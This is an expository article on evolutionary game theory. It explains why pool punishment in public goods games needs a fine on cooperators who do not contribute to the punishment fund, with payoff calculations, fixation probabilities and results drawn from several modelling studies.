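# Pool punishment and second-order free-riders: why well-mixed populations need a fine on non-contributors, and how spatial structure can replace it

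## The public goods game, the punishment fund and two kinds of free-riding

Pool punishment is a way of enforcing contributions to a shared project. Some or all of the people involved pay in advance into a common fund, which pays for finding and fining those who give nothing to the project, much as taxes pay for a police force. People who contribute to the project but not to the fund get the same protection without paying the fee, so they end up better off than those who pay it. If people tend to copy whoever does best, the fund should lose its payers one after another.

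Researchers have studied this weakness mostly with evolutionary game theory. Classical game theory assumes that players are perfectly rational, whereas evolutionary game theory, as Szabó and Fáth explain in *Evolutionary games on graphs*, assumes their reasoning is limited and tracks how common each strategy becomes over time. In the standard models, where any player can meet any other, the fund lasts only if it fines people who do not pay into it. In some models where players interact only with their neighbours, it can last without those fines.

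### The game and its two versions

Both kinds of model build on the public goods game. Each of the N players in a group decides whether to pay a fixed amount c into a common project. The payments grow by a factor r > 1, and all players share the proceeds, whether or not they paid. Farmers along an irrigation canal are in roughly this position, because cleaning the canal brings water to all of them, including those who didn't help.

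In the version of the game that the spatial models use, all N players share the proceeds equally. If n of a player's co-players contribute, the player earns rc(n + 1)/N − c by contributing too and rcn/N by not contributing. Each contribution therefore returns rc/N to the player who made it. When r is less than N, this is less than c, so selfish players do better to keep their money whatever the others do. If they all do this, they all earn nothing, although each would have earned (r − 1)c if all had contributed. When r exceeds N, the dilemma disappears because players get back more than they contribute. *Phase diagrams for the spatial public goods game with pool-punishment* (Szolnoki, Szabó and Perc, 2011) therefore keeps r between 1 and its group size of five.

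In the other version, which economists call "others-only", a contribution is shared among the remaining N − 1 players and the contributor gets none of it back. Contributors earn rcn/(N − 1) − c and non-contributors earn rcn/(N − 1), so contributing lowers a player's payoff by exactly c, however large r is. Sigmund, Hauert and colleagues (2010) preferred this harsher version in *Social Control and the Social Contract* because their model lets players stay out of the game, which can make groups very small. If r = 3 and the proceeds are shared among all players, a group of two faces no dilemma, because each unit contributed returns 1.5 to the contributor. Under the others-only rule, players always have an incentive to withhold.

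### Five strategies, and when each one pays

A defector takes part in the game but contributes nothing. A cooperator pays c into the project but nothing towards punishment. A pool punisher pays c and, before the game begins, a fee g into the punishment fund. A peer punisher pays c and, after seeing what the others do, personally fines each defector in the group, at a cost for every fine. Non-participants stay out of the game and receive a fixed income σ.

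Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues (2010), in *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the Commons*, put all five into one model. They set σ between zero, which everyone earns when all defect, and (r − 1)c − g, which everyone earns in a group of pool punishers. Staying out is then better than a failed project and worse than a working one. A player who wants to take part but finds no partner also earns σ.

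The important difference between the two kinds of punisher is when they pay. Sigmund and colleagues liken pool punishers to settlers who pay a sheriff to keep order. Pool punishers pay g whether or not anyone defects. Peer punishers punish defectors themselves and pay for each one, so a peer punisher among four defectors pays four times, while a pool punisher still pays g once. In a group without defectors, a peer punisher earns exactly what a cooperator earns, and a pool punisher earns g less.

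The fine, b, means different things in different models. In the model of Sigmund and his co-authors, a defector loses b for each pool punisher in the group. They justify this by treating the fine as an average, since twice as many controls make a free-rider twice as likely to be caught. Szolnoki and colleagues instead charge a defector a flat b if the group contains at least one pool punisher, however many there are. *Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs* (2024) also uses the flat fine. With b = 0.7, a defector in a group with four pool punishers therefore loses 2.8 in the first kind of model and 0.7 in the second.

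### Enforcement funds outside the models

Ostrom (1990), in *Governing the Commons*, collected cases of communities that manage their own pastures, forests and irrigation water, and several of them run something close to a punishment fund. Around Alicante, in eastern Spain, the farmers' irrigation community employs ditch-riders who open and close the gates to every farm. It charges its regular expenses to everyone who holds a water right. During three watering rounds a year, right-holders must pay these charges when they apply for the vouchers that entitle them to water. This makes it hard for a farmer to get water without helping to pay the ditch-riders. Japanese mountain villages hired "detectives" who patrolled the common land every day, on horseback and in pairs, looking for people who cut grass or timber out of season.

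These real funds are more complicated than the modelled ones. The Japanese detectives could demand cash and sake from the people they caught. In Castellón, a Spanish irrigation district whose books of fines survive for 1443 and 1486, the official in charge received two-thirds of each fine and the accuser the rest, so offenders paid part of the cost of enforcement. In the models, the punishers pay all of it and the fines go to no one. Guards brought roughly two-thirds of the Castellón cases and ordinary farmers the rest, so pool and peer enforcement worked side by side. The fines there were also tiny, a few pennies at most, whereas modellers often set the fine b at a size comparable to the contribution.

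Ostrom also reduced the idea to a small game in the book's opening chapter, *Reflections on the commons*. Two herders share a meadow. Each earns 10 if both limit their herds and nothing if neither does. They can hire an enforcer, but only under a contract that both accept, and they will only accept splitting the bill equally. The contract is worth having as long as each pays less than 10.

Enforcement in this game requires both herders to agree to pay for it, so a herder who refuses cannot benefit from the other's payment. The pool-punishment models drop this requirement. Each player decides alone whether to pay g, and the fund operates with however many players pay.

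### The second kind of free-riding

Once individuals can choose whether to pay into the punishment fund, the fund itself becomes a public good, a point that *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons* treats as central to the problem. Everyone gains from the extra contributions that the threat of a fine brings in, including people who paid nothing towards the threat. The literature calls cooperators second-order free-riders because they do their share of the common work but don't pay for the policing.

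Within any one group, a cooperator and a pool punisher receive the same return from the project and pay the same c, so the cooperator earns exactly g more, however many defectors there are. Raising the fine on defectors does not change this gap. Second-order punishment, which fines cooperators as well as defectors, can close it. A fund can readily impose this fine because punishers pay into it before the game starts, which identifies everyone else as a non-payer. Peer punishers have more trouble imposing it because they can't be distinguished from cooperators in a group where everyone contributes.

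In an example group of five, four players are pool punishers and the fifth can choose any strategy. The returns from each contribution are shared among the other players. Sigmund and his co-authors used the following values in their simulations, which also apply here: r = 3, c = 1, g = 0.7, a fine of 0.7 per pool punisher and an outside income σ of 1.

If the fifth player defects, it collects a quarter of 3 from each of the four punishers' contributions, 3 in all, and pays four fines of 0.7, which leaves it with 0.2. Each punisher collects from only the three other contributors, 2.25 in all, and keeps 0.55 after paying 1 to the project and 0.7 to the fund. If the fifth player cooperates, all five collect 3. The cooperator then keeps 2 after paying 1 to the project, while each punisher keeps 1.3 because it also pays 0.7 to the fund.

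| What the fifth player does | Its payoff | Payoff of each pool punisher |
|---|---|---|
| Defects | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| Cooperates, and the fund fines only defectors | 2 | 1.3 |
| Cooperates, and the fund fines cooperators too | −0.8 | 1.3 |
| Joins the pool punishers | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Stays out of the game | 1 | 1.3 |

If the fund fines only defectors, defecting is the fifth player's worst choice. The best is to cooperate without joining the fund, which gives a payoff of 2, 0.7 more than joining. A second-order fine of 2.8 reduces the cooperator's payoff to −0.8 and makes joining the best choice.

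The cooperator does the four punishers no direct harm, since they earn 1.3 whether or not the fifth player joins them. The harm comes later, if one of them sees that the cooperator earns 2 and stops paying the fee, which shrinks the fund. If the fifth player then defects, the defector faces three fines and keeps 0.9, more than the remaining punishers' 0.55 but less than the new cooperator's 1.25. If a second punisher also stops paying, the defector keeps 1.6, the highest payoff in the group, and the fund no longer deters defection.

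Four peer punishers, each paying 0.7 per fine, would also have earned 0.55 against a defector. With a cooperator in the defector's place, they would have earned 2, the same as the cooperator.

### How strategies spread

Whether the punishers do in fact switch depends on how players learn. The models share a simple rule. From time to time one player, i, compares its payoff with that of another, j, and adopts j's strategy with probability

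1 / (1 + exp[−s(Pj − Pi)]),

where Pi and Pj are the two payoffs and s, the imitation strength, measures how much players care about the difference. At s = 0 they toss a coin. Take a pool punisher earning 1.3 who looks at a cooperator earning 2. With s = 1 the punisher switches with a probability of about 67 per cent, and with s = 10 the probability is 99.9 per cent. A switch in the opposite direction remains possible, at 33 per cent and 0.1 per cent respectively. In the limit of very large s, which theorists call strong imitation, players always copy someone who earns more and never someone who earns less. Szolnoki and colleagues use the same formula but write it with a noise level K, which is 1/s; their K of 0.5 corresponds to s = 2.

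Imitation alone cannot bring back a strategy that has died out, so Sigmund and colleagues add exploration, in which a player switches to another strategy at random with a small probability μ. If μ is very small, a newly introduced strategy either takes over the population or disappears before the next one arrives. The population then hardly ever contains more than two strategies at once, so one can work out the long-run behavior by comparing strategies in pairs to see which can displace which. Their simulations used a population of 100 and values of μ as low as one in a million.

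In a well-mixed population of M players, each group of N is a random sample, and any player may imitate any other. Players compare payoffs averaged over many such groups, because the model assumes that they interact often and reconsider their strategy only occasionally. Everyone faces the same mixture of co-players, so a cooperator's advantage of g over a pool punisher holds across the entire population.

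In a structured population each player has a fixed place and fixed neighbours. Szolnoki and colleagues used a square lattice with opposite edges joined, so every player has k = 4 neighbours. Each player and its neighbours form a group of N = 5. A player therefore takes part in five overlapping games, one centred on itself and one on each neighbour, with twelve different co-players in all. It adds up its payoffs from these games, then picks one of its neighbours at random and applies the imitation rule. There is no random exploration, and the simulations start with the strategies scattered over the lattice in equal proportions.

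Because players copy their neighbours, patches of a single strategy form. Pool punishers inside a patch have no cooperators next to them, so they compare unfavourably with cooperators only along the borders between patches. The fund's protection is also local. A defector pays a fine only if one of its groups contains a pool punisher, so a defector deep among cooperators pays nothing. Cooperators far from punishers therefore lose the protection they had received without contributing to the fund.

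## Why pool punishers lose when cooperators are not fined

If the fund fines only defectors, a pool punisher in a well-mixed population earns exactly g less than a cooperator whenever the game takes place. This gap does not depend on the number of defectors, r or b. In most of the models below, a defector pays b for each pool punisher in its group, but a flat fine would leave the gap the same.

If everyone has to play, the game always takes place, but in the voluntary game a player who wants to take part sometimes finds no partner, and then earns σ and pays no fee. The average gap in the voluntary game is therefore g multiplied by the probability of finding at least one partner. That probability is still 94 per cent with groups of five and half of a large population staying out.

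### How fast the punishers disappear

For very large populations, theorists often use the replicator equation, which ignores chance. In this equation, a strategy's share of the population grows at a rate equal to its own payoff minus the population's average payoff. Let v be the share of pool punishers and x the share of cooperators, with payoffs Pv and Px, and let P̄ be the average payoff. Then

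d(ln v)/dt = Pv − P̄ and d(ln x)/dt = Px − P̄.

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes the average. In the compulsory game this leaves

d(ln(v/x))/dt = Pv − Px = −g, so v/x = (v₀/x₀) exp(−gt),

where v₀ and x₀ are the starting shares. With g = 0.7, a population that starts with 99 pool punishers for every cooperator has equal numbers of the two after 6.6 units of time, and 99 cooperators for every punisher after 13.1. (How long a unit lasts depends on how often players revise their strategies.) Defectors lower the payoffs of both types equally, so they drop out of the calculation. A heavier fine can reduce the number of defectors for a while, but it can't slow the shift from punishers to cooperators.

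Because x cannot exceed 1, v falls to zero when the ratio does. Defectors then rarely meet a punisher, and they earn c more than cooperators in the others-only game, or c − rc/N more if all players share the proceeds. The compulsory game therefore ends with everyone defecting whenever all three strategies are present at the start.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Evolutionary dynamics in the public goods games with switching between punishment and exclusion*, analysed the shared version, with r below N. In their model, monitoring the group also slightly lowers the pool punishers' payoff, which widens the gap a little. They found four equilibria: the three uniform populations and one mixture of defectors and pool punishers. Only the all-defector equilibrium is stable.

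Without cooperators, the blend of pool punishers and defectors marks a threshold. Defectors are driven towards extinction if punishers start above it, and punishers disappear if they start below it. In one example, with N = 5, r = 3, c = 1, a fee and a fine of 0.4 each, and a monitoring cost of 0.1, the threshold is 56 per cent punishers. Even a small number of cooperators removes this protection. When punishers start at 90 per cent, defectors at first become very rare, but cooperators gradually replace the punishers, and the few remaining defectors then multiply.

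The flat fine gives no better result. *Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs* reports that in well-mixed populations some starting mixtures lead to universal defection however strong the punishment is. The calculation above also applies to a flat fine, and it shows that the only mixtures that escape universal defection are those that start with no cooperators or no defectors.

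The result does not depend on the replicator equation either. Under the imitation rule introduced earlier, any third player is more likely to copy a cooperator than a pool punisher, and a cooperator is less likely than a punisher to switch. The ratio v/x therefore still always falls, though no longer at a constant rate.

### Peer punishers pay only while there are defectors

A peer punisher's disadvantage shrinks as defectors become rarer. If each fine costs the punisher 0.7 and groups have five members, a peer punisher earns on average 0.28 less than a cooperator when 10% of the population defects, 0.028 less when 1% defects, and the same when nobody does. A pool punisher earns 0.7 less than a cooperator in all three cases.

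Peer punishers therefore also decline relative to cooperators, but only until the defectors are gone. In a very large population, the mixture of peer punishers and cooperators then stops changing. Sigmund and colleagues show that this mixture can resist new defectors as long as the share of peer punishers exceeds c/((N − 1)b), where b is the fine each peer punisher imposes. With c = 1, N = 5 and b = 0.7, the threshold is 36 per cent.

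When two players have equal payoffs, one copies the other with probability 1/2. In a finite population, the number of cooperators therefore rises and falls at random until one of the two strategies disappears, a process called neutral drift. If one cooperator appears among M − 1 peer punishers, its strategy takes over the whole population with probability 1/M, because with equal payoffs each of the M players' strategies is equally likely to be the one that everyone eventually adopts.

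### The chance that one newcomer takes over

*Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons* puts drift and payoff differences into a single formula. Suppose that everyone in a population of M uses strategy k, and one player switches at random to strategy l. The fixation probability ρ is the chance that imitation spreads l to the whole population:

ρ = 1 / (1 + Σ exp[s(D₁ + D₂ + … + D_q)]), where the sum runs over q = 1, …, M − 1.

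Here D₁ is the old strategy's payoff minus the new strategy's when one player uses the new strategy, D₂ is the same difference when two players do, and so on. When these differences are large and positive, the sum is very large and ρ is very small.

For a cooperator among pool punishers in the compulsory game, every D equals −g. With g = 0.7, M = 100 and s = 1, the formula gives ρ = 0.50. The cooperator fails about half the time because, at this imitation strength, it may copy a punisher before anyone copies it. At s = 10 it succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time. For a pool punisher among cooperators, every D equals +g, and at s = 1 its chance of success is about 4 in 10³¹. For a cooperator among peer punishers, every D is zero, so ρ is 1 per cent for any s.

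Under strong imitation, the formula reduces to a few rules. A newcomer whose strategy always earns more is certain to take over. If its strategy would earn less at any point before it takes over, it never does. If the payoffs are always equal, it takes over with probability 1/M. If they are equal only until m players use the newcomer's strategy, and that strategy earns more from then on, the probability is 1/m.

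Under these rules, the model can be treated as a sequence of uniform populations when exploration is rare. According to Sigmund and colleagues, this is a good approximation if the exploration rate μ is far below 1/M² (one in ten thousand for M = 100) and no two strategies can coexist stably. The second condition holds throughout their models.

### The compulsory game

With three strategies, each newcomer is equally likely to use either of the two that are absent. In a population of pool punishers, half of the newcomers are cooperators, who take over because they save the fee. The other half are defectors, who fail if the fines are heavy enough that c + g is less than (N − 1)b. This holds in the five-player example, where c + g is 1.7 and (N − 1)b is 2.8. Each newcomer therefore has a probability of 1/2 of being a cooperator and replacing the pool punishers.

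In a population of cooperators, a newcomer who joins the fund earns less than everyone else and disappears. A newcomer who defects saves c and takes over. Each newcomer again has a 1/2 chance of changing the population.

Nothing can displace a population of defectors. A lone pool punisher would contribute 1 to the project and 0.7 to the fund and get nothing back, while the defectors would earn roughly zero. It could fine only the few defectors in its own groups, so its fines would hardly lower the average payoff of defectors overall.

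Cooperators replace a population of pool punishers after an average of two newcomers, and defectors replace the cooperators after an average of two more. The defectors then remain permanently, so the long-run shares of cooperators, defectors and pool punishers are (0, 1, 0).

### The voluntary game

Adding non-participants allows the population to leave the state in which everyone defects. There are now four strategies, so a newcomer uses each of the three absent ones with probability 1/3. *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons* derives the following transition matrix for strong imitation and rare exploration. Each row gives the probability that each strategy will make up the whole population once a single newcomer's strategy has either taken over or disappeared.

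| Population now | Cooperators next | Defectors next | Non-participants next | Pool punishers next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Defectors | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Non-participants | 1/6 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| Pool punishers | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |

The payoffs behind these entries are easiest to follow with the earlier values: r = 3, c = 1, g = b = 0.7, σ = 1 and N = 5.

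Only cooperators can displace pool punishers. The punishers earn 1.3 each, so nobody copies a player who drops out and earns 1. A lone defector meets four punishers in every game and is left with 0.2, while the punishers' average stays close to 1.3 because few of their groups contain the defector. A lone cooperator earns about 2, so the others copy it.

Only defectors can displace a population of cooperators. Cooperators earn 2 each, more than a non-participant or a pool punisher would, but a defector among them collects 3 and contributes nothing.

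Only non-participants can replace defectors. When everyone defects, everyone earns zero, so a player who stays out and receives 1 does better. Contributing would still lower a player's payoff, whether or not they also pay the fee for the punishment pool.

Once nobody takes part, the first player who wants to play finds no partner and earns 1 like everyone else. This player is as likely to give up as to be copied. If the player is a cooperator and someone copies it, the two sometimes land in the same group and earn 2 each, so cooperation spreads. Two pool punishers earn 1.3 each, also more than 1, so their strategy spreads too. Each strategy therefore takes over half the time once it appears. Since each has a 1/3 chance of appearing, the probability that it appears and takes over is 1/6. Two defectors who meet earn zero, so defectors can't take over a population of non-participants.

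The population thus goes from defectors to non-participants. From there it goes to cooperators, either directly or through pool punishers, and then back to defectors. The long-run shares are 2/7 each for cooperators, defectors and non-participants, and 1/7 for pool punishers.

These shares are correct if each population gains as much as it loses at every step:

- Pool punishers gain 2/7 × 1/6 = 1/21 from non-participants and lose 1/7 × 1/3 = 1/21 to cooperators.
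- Cooperators gain 1/21 from non-participants and 1/21 from pool punishers, and lose 2/7 × 1/3 = 2/21 to defectors.
- Defectors gain 2/21 from cooperators and lose 2/21 to non-participants.
- Non-participants gain 2/21 from defectors and lose 1/21 each to cooperators and pool punishers.

Pool punishers have the smallest share because only half of the cycles pass through them. Their populations last for an average of three newcomers, which is no longer than the other populations last.

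All this movement between types barely raises income. Uniform populations of cooperators, defectors, non-participants and pool punishers earn 2, 0, 1 and 1.3 respectively, so the long-run average income is 7.3/7, or about 1.04, while everyone could have earned 1 by never playing. Without any punishment, the long-run shares of cooperators, defectors and non-participants are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, and the average income is exactly 1.

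Simulations agree with the result from this extreme limiting case. Sigmund and colleagues simulated 100 players in groups of eight, with a fee and fine of 0.2, an outside income of 0.5 and one random strategy switch per million updates. They varied the imitation strength and found that, without a fine on cooperators, cooperation persisted at intermediate levels and pool punishers did worst of the four strategies.

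### Why opting out restarts cooperation but does not save the fund

Staying out of the game guarantees an income that doesn't depend on anyone else. Players earn less than this when everyone defects, so universal defection can't last. But in the compulsory game, a defector who earns nothing has no better strategy to copy.

After the defectors have left the game, contributing becomes worthwhile again because the few remaining participants are no longer mostly free-riders. For a very large population, Sigmund and colleagues calculate how many defectors cooperators can tolerate before staying out gives a higher payoff. With r = 3, c = 1 and σ = 1, the limit is one defector for every two cooperators. The same calculation for pool punishers with a fee of 0.7 gives one defector for every nine contributors. The fee therefore makes it easier for defectors to undo a new start, but the transition matrix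 doesn't include this effect because it assumes that newcomers arrive one at a time, when no defectors are present.

There is a second reason in the version where all participants share the proceeds. Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues, in *Via Freedom to Coercion* (2007), point out that groups become small when most people stay out. In a group of two with r = 3, a contributor gets back more than it put in. A defector still earns more than a cooperator in the same group, but each cooperator's contribution raises the return in its own group. When most groups are small enough, cooperators therefore earn more than defectors on average across groups, an example of Simpson's paradox. This advantage is brief because it attracts more participants, and as groups grow, defectors earn more again.

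None of this changes the comparison between a cooperator and a pool punisher. Both benefit equally when defectors leave, but only the punisher pays the fee. The option of staying out also doesn't help a population of pool punishers, because the cooperators who undermine it want to take part.

Sasaki, Uchida and Chen (2015), in *Voluntary rewards mediate the evolution of pool punishment for maintaining public goods*, studied a very large population in which cooperators, defectors and non-participants rise and fall in endless cycles. They found that a few pool punishers could not spread there because their average growth rate is negative. Over a full cycle, cooperators return to the share they started with, so their average growth rate is zero. Pool punishers grow more slowly than cooperators whenever the game takes place, so their average must be below zero.

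In the finite model, pool punishers prevail one-seventh of the time, because cooperators sometimes die out by chance and the next type to appear happens to be a pool punisher. In a very large population, some cooperators always remain, so the fund never gets started. Sasaki and colleagues started populations with pool punishers in the majority. Without a fine on cooperators, the compulsory game still ended in universal defection, and the voluntary game ended in cycles without punishers.

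### Adding peer punishers

If peer punishers join the voluntary game, they dominate the population most of the time. Without pool punishers, the long-run shares of cooperators, defectors, non-participants and peer punishers are (2, 2, 2, M + 2)/(M + 8). For M = 100, the peer punishers' share is 94 per cent.

With all five strategies in the game, the shares of cooperators, defectors, non-participants, pool punishers and peer punishers become (6, 6, 4, 1, 3M + 6)/(3M + 23), as *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons* shows. For M = 100 this gives:

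| Strategy | Long-run share without peer punishers | Long-run share with peer punishers |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperators | 28.6% | 1.9% |
| Defectors | 28.6% | 1.9% |
| Non-participants | 28.6% | 1.2% |
| Pool punishers | 14.3% | 0.3% |
| Peer punishers | – | 94.7% |

Both cooperators and peer punishers can now replace pool punishers. A peer punisher among pool punishers never meets a defector, so it has no one to fine and, like a cooperator, avoids the pool fee. Half of all newcomers are cooperators or peer punishers, and either type takes over, so a population of pool punishers lasts for two newcomers on average. Only a cooperator can replace a population of peer punishers. One in four newcomers is a cooperator, and one in a hundred of those takes over by drift, so peer punishers last for 400 newcomers on average.

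Peer punishers' advantage also grows with population size, because drift takes over less often. With 1,000 players, peer punishers would dominate more than 99 per cent of the time and pool punishers 0.03 per cent.

The figure of 95 per cent depends on strong imitation, but peer punishers still dominate when imitation is weaker. Hauert and colleagues left out pool punishers and used a rule in which a player's chance of being imitated rises only in proportion to payoff. Imposing a fine of 1 reduced the punisher's payoff by 0.3. Peer punishers prevailed 72 per cent of the time, against 14 per cent for cooperators, 9 per cent for non-participants and 5 per cent for defectors.

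More frequent exploration is a greater threat because it keeps supplying defectors, whom peer punishers must pay to fine. *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons* reports simulations with 100 players, an imitation strength of 10 and a cost of 0.7 per fine. In these simulations, random switching in about 1% of updates was enough to destroy cooperation, and most players then stayed out.

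Peer punishers also need participation to be voluntary. When cooperators replace them by drift, defectors take over next, and contributors can return only if players can opt out of the game. If participation is compulsory, peer punishers at M = 100 withstand 200 newcomers on average, compared with two for pool punishers, but the population still ends up defecting. Hauert and colleagues found one exception, at high exploration rates. There, a steady supply of defectors kept the punishers ahead, because cooperators could no longer spread while there was nobody to punish.

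## How fining non-contributing cooperators makes the fund stable

If the fund fines only defectors, a pool punisher earns less than a cooperator by the fee g, however many punishers there are. With second-order punishment, the fund also fines cooperators. In the model of Sigmund and colleagues, they pay the same fine as defectors, b for each pool punisher in the group. The fine grows with the number of punishers while the fee stays at g, so whether punishers or cooperators earn more depends on how many punishers there are.

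### How many punishers the fund needs

If pool punishers make up a share v of a large population, a player meets (N − 1)v of them in an average game. A cooperator saves the fee but loses b(N − 1)v in fines, so in the compulsory game

Pv − Px = b(N − 1)v − g.

Punishers do better than cooperators once the fraction of punishers, v, exceeds g/[b(N − 1)]. With g = b = 0.7 and N = 5, this threshold is 0.7/2.8, or 25 per cent. With 10 per cent punishers, a cooperator loses 0.28 in fines but saves 0.7 by not contributing to the fund, so the fund shrinks. With 50 per cent, the fines come to 1.4 and the fund gains members. Game theorists call this a coordination game, because each strategy does best when enough other players have chosen it.

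Defectors are harder to deter because they save the contribution c as well as the fee g. Punishers earn more than defectors only if b(N − 1)v exceeds c + g, which requires a share v of 61 per cent when c = 1.

In a very large population where participation is compulsory, punishers earn the most and take over if they start above 61 per cent of the total. If they start below 25 per cent, they earn the least, and everyone ends up defecting. Between these shares, they earn more than cooperators but less than defectors, so the outcome depends on how many of each there are. With punishers at 50 per cent, for example, their share at first rises if fewer than 35 per cent of the population defects and falls if more do.

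The second-order fine can be smaller than the fine on defectors. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2024), in *Revisiting institutional punishment in the N-person prisoner's dilemma*, analyzed a compulsory game in which neither fine grows with the number of punishers. Their fund operates only if a minimum number of group members pay, and each additional payer lowers the fee for all payers. In one of their examples, the minimum is a fifth of the group, so the fee falls from 1.5 to 0.3 when everybody pays. A fine of 0.6 on cooperators was enough to make a population of punishers stable, while the fine on defectors was 3. When the fine on cooperators was only 0.15, less than the 0.3 fee, cooperators replaced the punishers and defectors then replaced the cooperators.

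The smaller fine raises the share of punishers needed to sustain the fund. In groups of ten, punishers had to make up 24 per cent of the population to prevail against defectors alone, but 51 per cent to prevail against cooperators alone. Universal defection was stable at every setting.

### Why no single newcomer can displace the punishers

A lone defector or non-participant among pool punishers cannot spread even without the second-order fine. With the fine, a lone cooperator earns −0.8 while the punishers earn about 1.3 each, so nobody has a reason to copy it. The same goes for a lone peer punisher, because the fund fines anyone who hasn't paid into it. If it didn't fine peer punishers, they would save the fee and displace the pool punishers, just as unfined cooperators do.

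The second-order fine also makes takeover by chance very unlikely. At an imitation strength of s = 1, it lowers a cooperator's probability of taking over 100 pool punishers from 50 per cent to about 3 in 10³⁶, according to the fixation formula.

Under strong imitation and rare exploration, the fine changes only one row of the voluntary game's transition matrix. A population of pool punishers, which without the fine had a one-in-three chance of turning into cooperators with each newcomer, now stays as it is. A lone pool punisher still can't displace cooperators, because each cooperator loses less than 0.03 on average to the fines, while the fee is 0.7.

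Every other population is eventually replaced, so the long-run share of pool punishers is 100 per cent. The matrix implies that a population of defectors needs an average of 15 newcomers to become a population of pool punishers. *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons* gives the same long-run share when peer punishers are also present, but the change then takes much longer, about 430 newcomers for a population of 100. This is because peer punishers are as likely as pool punishers to replace a population of non-participants, and they then typically remain until 400 more newcomers have appeared.

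These figures assume strong imitation. When Sigmund and colleagues simulated groups of eight with a fee and fine of only 0.2, defectors could dominate at intermediate imitation strengths, where players quite often copy someone who earns less. The pool punishers won at higher strengths.

### Why peer punishers can hardly use the same rule

A fund knows from the advance payments who has not joined, even if nobody defects. A peer punisher learns that someone is a cooperator only by watching that person fail to fine a defector. This requires a defector among the other N − 2 members of the group. If a share y of a large population defects, the probability is

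1 − (1 − y)^(N − 2).

In a group of five that includes a cooperator and a peer punisher, the chance that at least one of the other three players defects is 27 per cent when one player in ten in the population defects, 3 per cent when one in a hundred does, and zero when nobody does. Suppose that 1 per cent of players defect and nearly all the others are peer punishers who also fine cooperators, again with a fine of b = 0.7 per punisher. A cooperator then pays an average of about 0.08 per game, compared with nearly 2.8 under a fund with equally wide membership.

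Peer punishers therefore lose most of their power over cooperators just when they have succeeded against defectors. If exploration is rare, they hardly ever use the second-order fine, because the population rarely contains cooperators, defectors and peer punishers at the same time. Their long-run share stays at about 94 per cent with or without the fine, and Sigmund and colleagues saw hardly any difference in their simulations.

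### Who punishes those who do not punish non-punishers?

Fining cooperators also lowers a punisher's payoff, so some players may fine only defectors. These third-order free-riders would earn more than players who fine both. Other players would then have to fine them, and fine anyone who failed to do so, and so on without end.

This regress undermines peer punishment. Each higher order of punishment applies only when someone has neglected the order below it, so it is needed less often. Players who would never impose such a rarely needed fine lose nothing by this, and they can become common by drift. Punishers one order down can then stop punishing without being fined, and each lower order fails in turn.

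A single fee to the fund pays for fines on both defectors and cooperators who don't contribute, so nobody can pay to punish defectors without also paying to punish those cooperators. Sigmund and colleagues add that the payment is a costly signal, which is hard to fake.

This reply depends on fining everyone who pays less than the full fee. Suppose the fund charges 0.5 to fine defectors and a separate 0.2 to fine cooperators who don't contribute. If it fines only players who pay nothing, someone who pays just the 0.5 earns 0.2 more than a full member, and the regress returns. If it instead fines everyone who pays less than 0.7, and each full member adds 0.7 to that fine, a partial payer loses up to 2.8 to save 0.2. The same rule would cover any number of further charges.

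A single fee therefore ends the regress among the players if the fund detects and fines every shortfall, as the model assumes it does. A real sheriff might take the money and leave non-payers alone, and the players would then need a way to discipline the sheriff.

Sasaki, Uchida and colleagues (2014), in *Evolution of sanctioning systems and opting out of games of life*, raise a different objection. They call second-order pool punishment tautological, because people must already regard non-payment as wrong before the fund can punish it. They propose instead that the first punishers pick on an outsider, and that onlookers infer from the punishment that the outsider did something bad. They offer this as a conjecture and don't model it. Their objection concerns the origin of the rule, so it doesn't affect the stability of a fund that already has one.

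### How the fund gets started

The second-order fine protects an existing fund but does little to help a new one start. The fund needs pool punishers to make up 25 per cent of the population among cooperators and 61 per cent among defectors, and the first pool punisher is far below both thresholds. The fund can start only in a population of non-participants, as is also the case when it fines only defectors. The second-order fine matters later, when the first cooperators arrive.

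Non-participants are therefore essential even though their long-run share is zero. *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation* similarly observes that, under peer punishment, cooperation depends on non-participants although they are uncommon in the long run.

In *The Evolution of Cooperation Through Institutional Incentives and Optional Participation*, Sasaki (2013) found a broader form of this effect. If penalties are large enough to make both cooperation and defection stable in a compulsory game, they eventually lead to cooperation when players can opt out. The fund is a little less certain to take over. When Sigmund and colleagues treated the population as infinitely large, the voluntary game ended with either everyone in the fund or nobody in the game, depending on the starting mixture. But a finite population with occasional newcomers gets repeated chances to leave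 the state where nobody plays.

The opening also depends on non-participants having no effect on the project. Song, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Non-participant externalities reshape the evolution of altruistic punishment*, dropped this assumption in a model with peer punishers. With r = 3 and an outside income of 0.5, peer punishers prevailed 86 per cent of the time when non-participants had no effect. When each non-participant added 1 to the common project, defectors prevailed all the time. Defectors benefited from what non-participants added, so leaving the game no longer gave a higher payoff than defecting. A fund would face the same obstacle, because it also needs non-participants to displace defectors first.

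### Why only defectors remain in the compulsory game

*Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons* reports that if nobody can opt out, only defectors remain in the long run, even when the fund fines cooperators who don't contribute to it. This is surprising because a population of pool punishers also resists every newcomer in the compulsory game. If players never copied anyone who earned less, either universal defection or universal pool punishment would last forever once established.

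With any finite imitation strength, players occasionally copy someone who earns less, and a long enough run of such accidents can move the population from universal defection to universal pool punishment or back. Both transitions are nearly impossible, so the outcome depends on which is more likely. Sigmund and colleagues explain why defectors win by the near impossibility of escaping universal defection, but that explanation is incomplete without a comparison to the chance of escaping universal pool punishment.

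Neither paper states the condition for this, but it follows from the fixation formula. Let ρ₁ be the chance that one pool punisher takes over a population of defectors, and ρ₂ the chance that one defector takes over a population of pool punishers. Dividing one by the other gives

ρ₁/ρ₂ = exp[s Σ (Pv − Py)],

where Py is the defectors' payoff and the sum runs over every mixture from one punisher to M − 1. In a large population, Pv − Py is b(N − 1)v − (c + g). The average of v over all these mixtures is one half, so

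ρ₁/ρ₂ ≈ exp{sM[b(N − 1)/2 − (c + g)]}.

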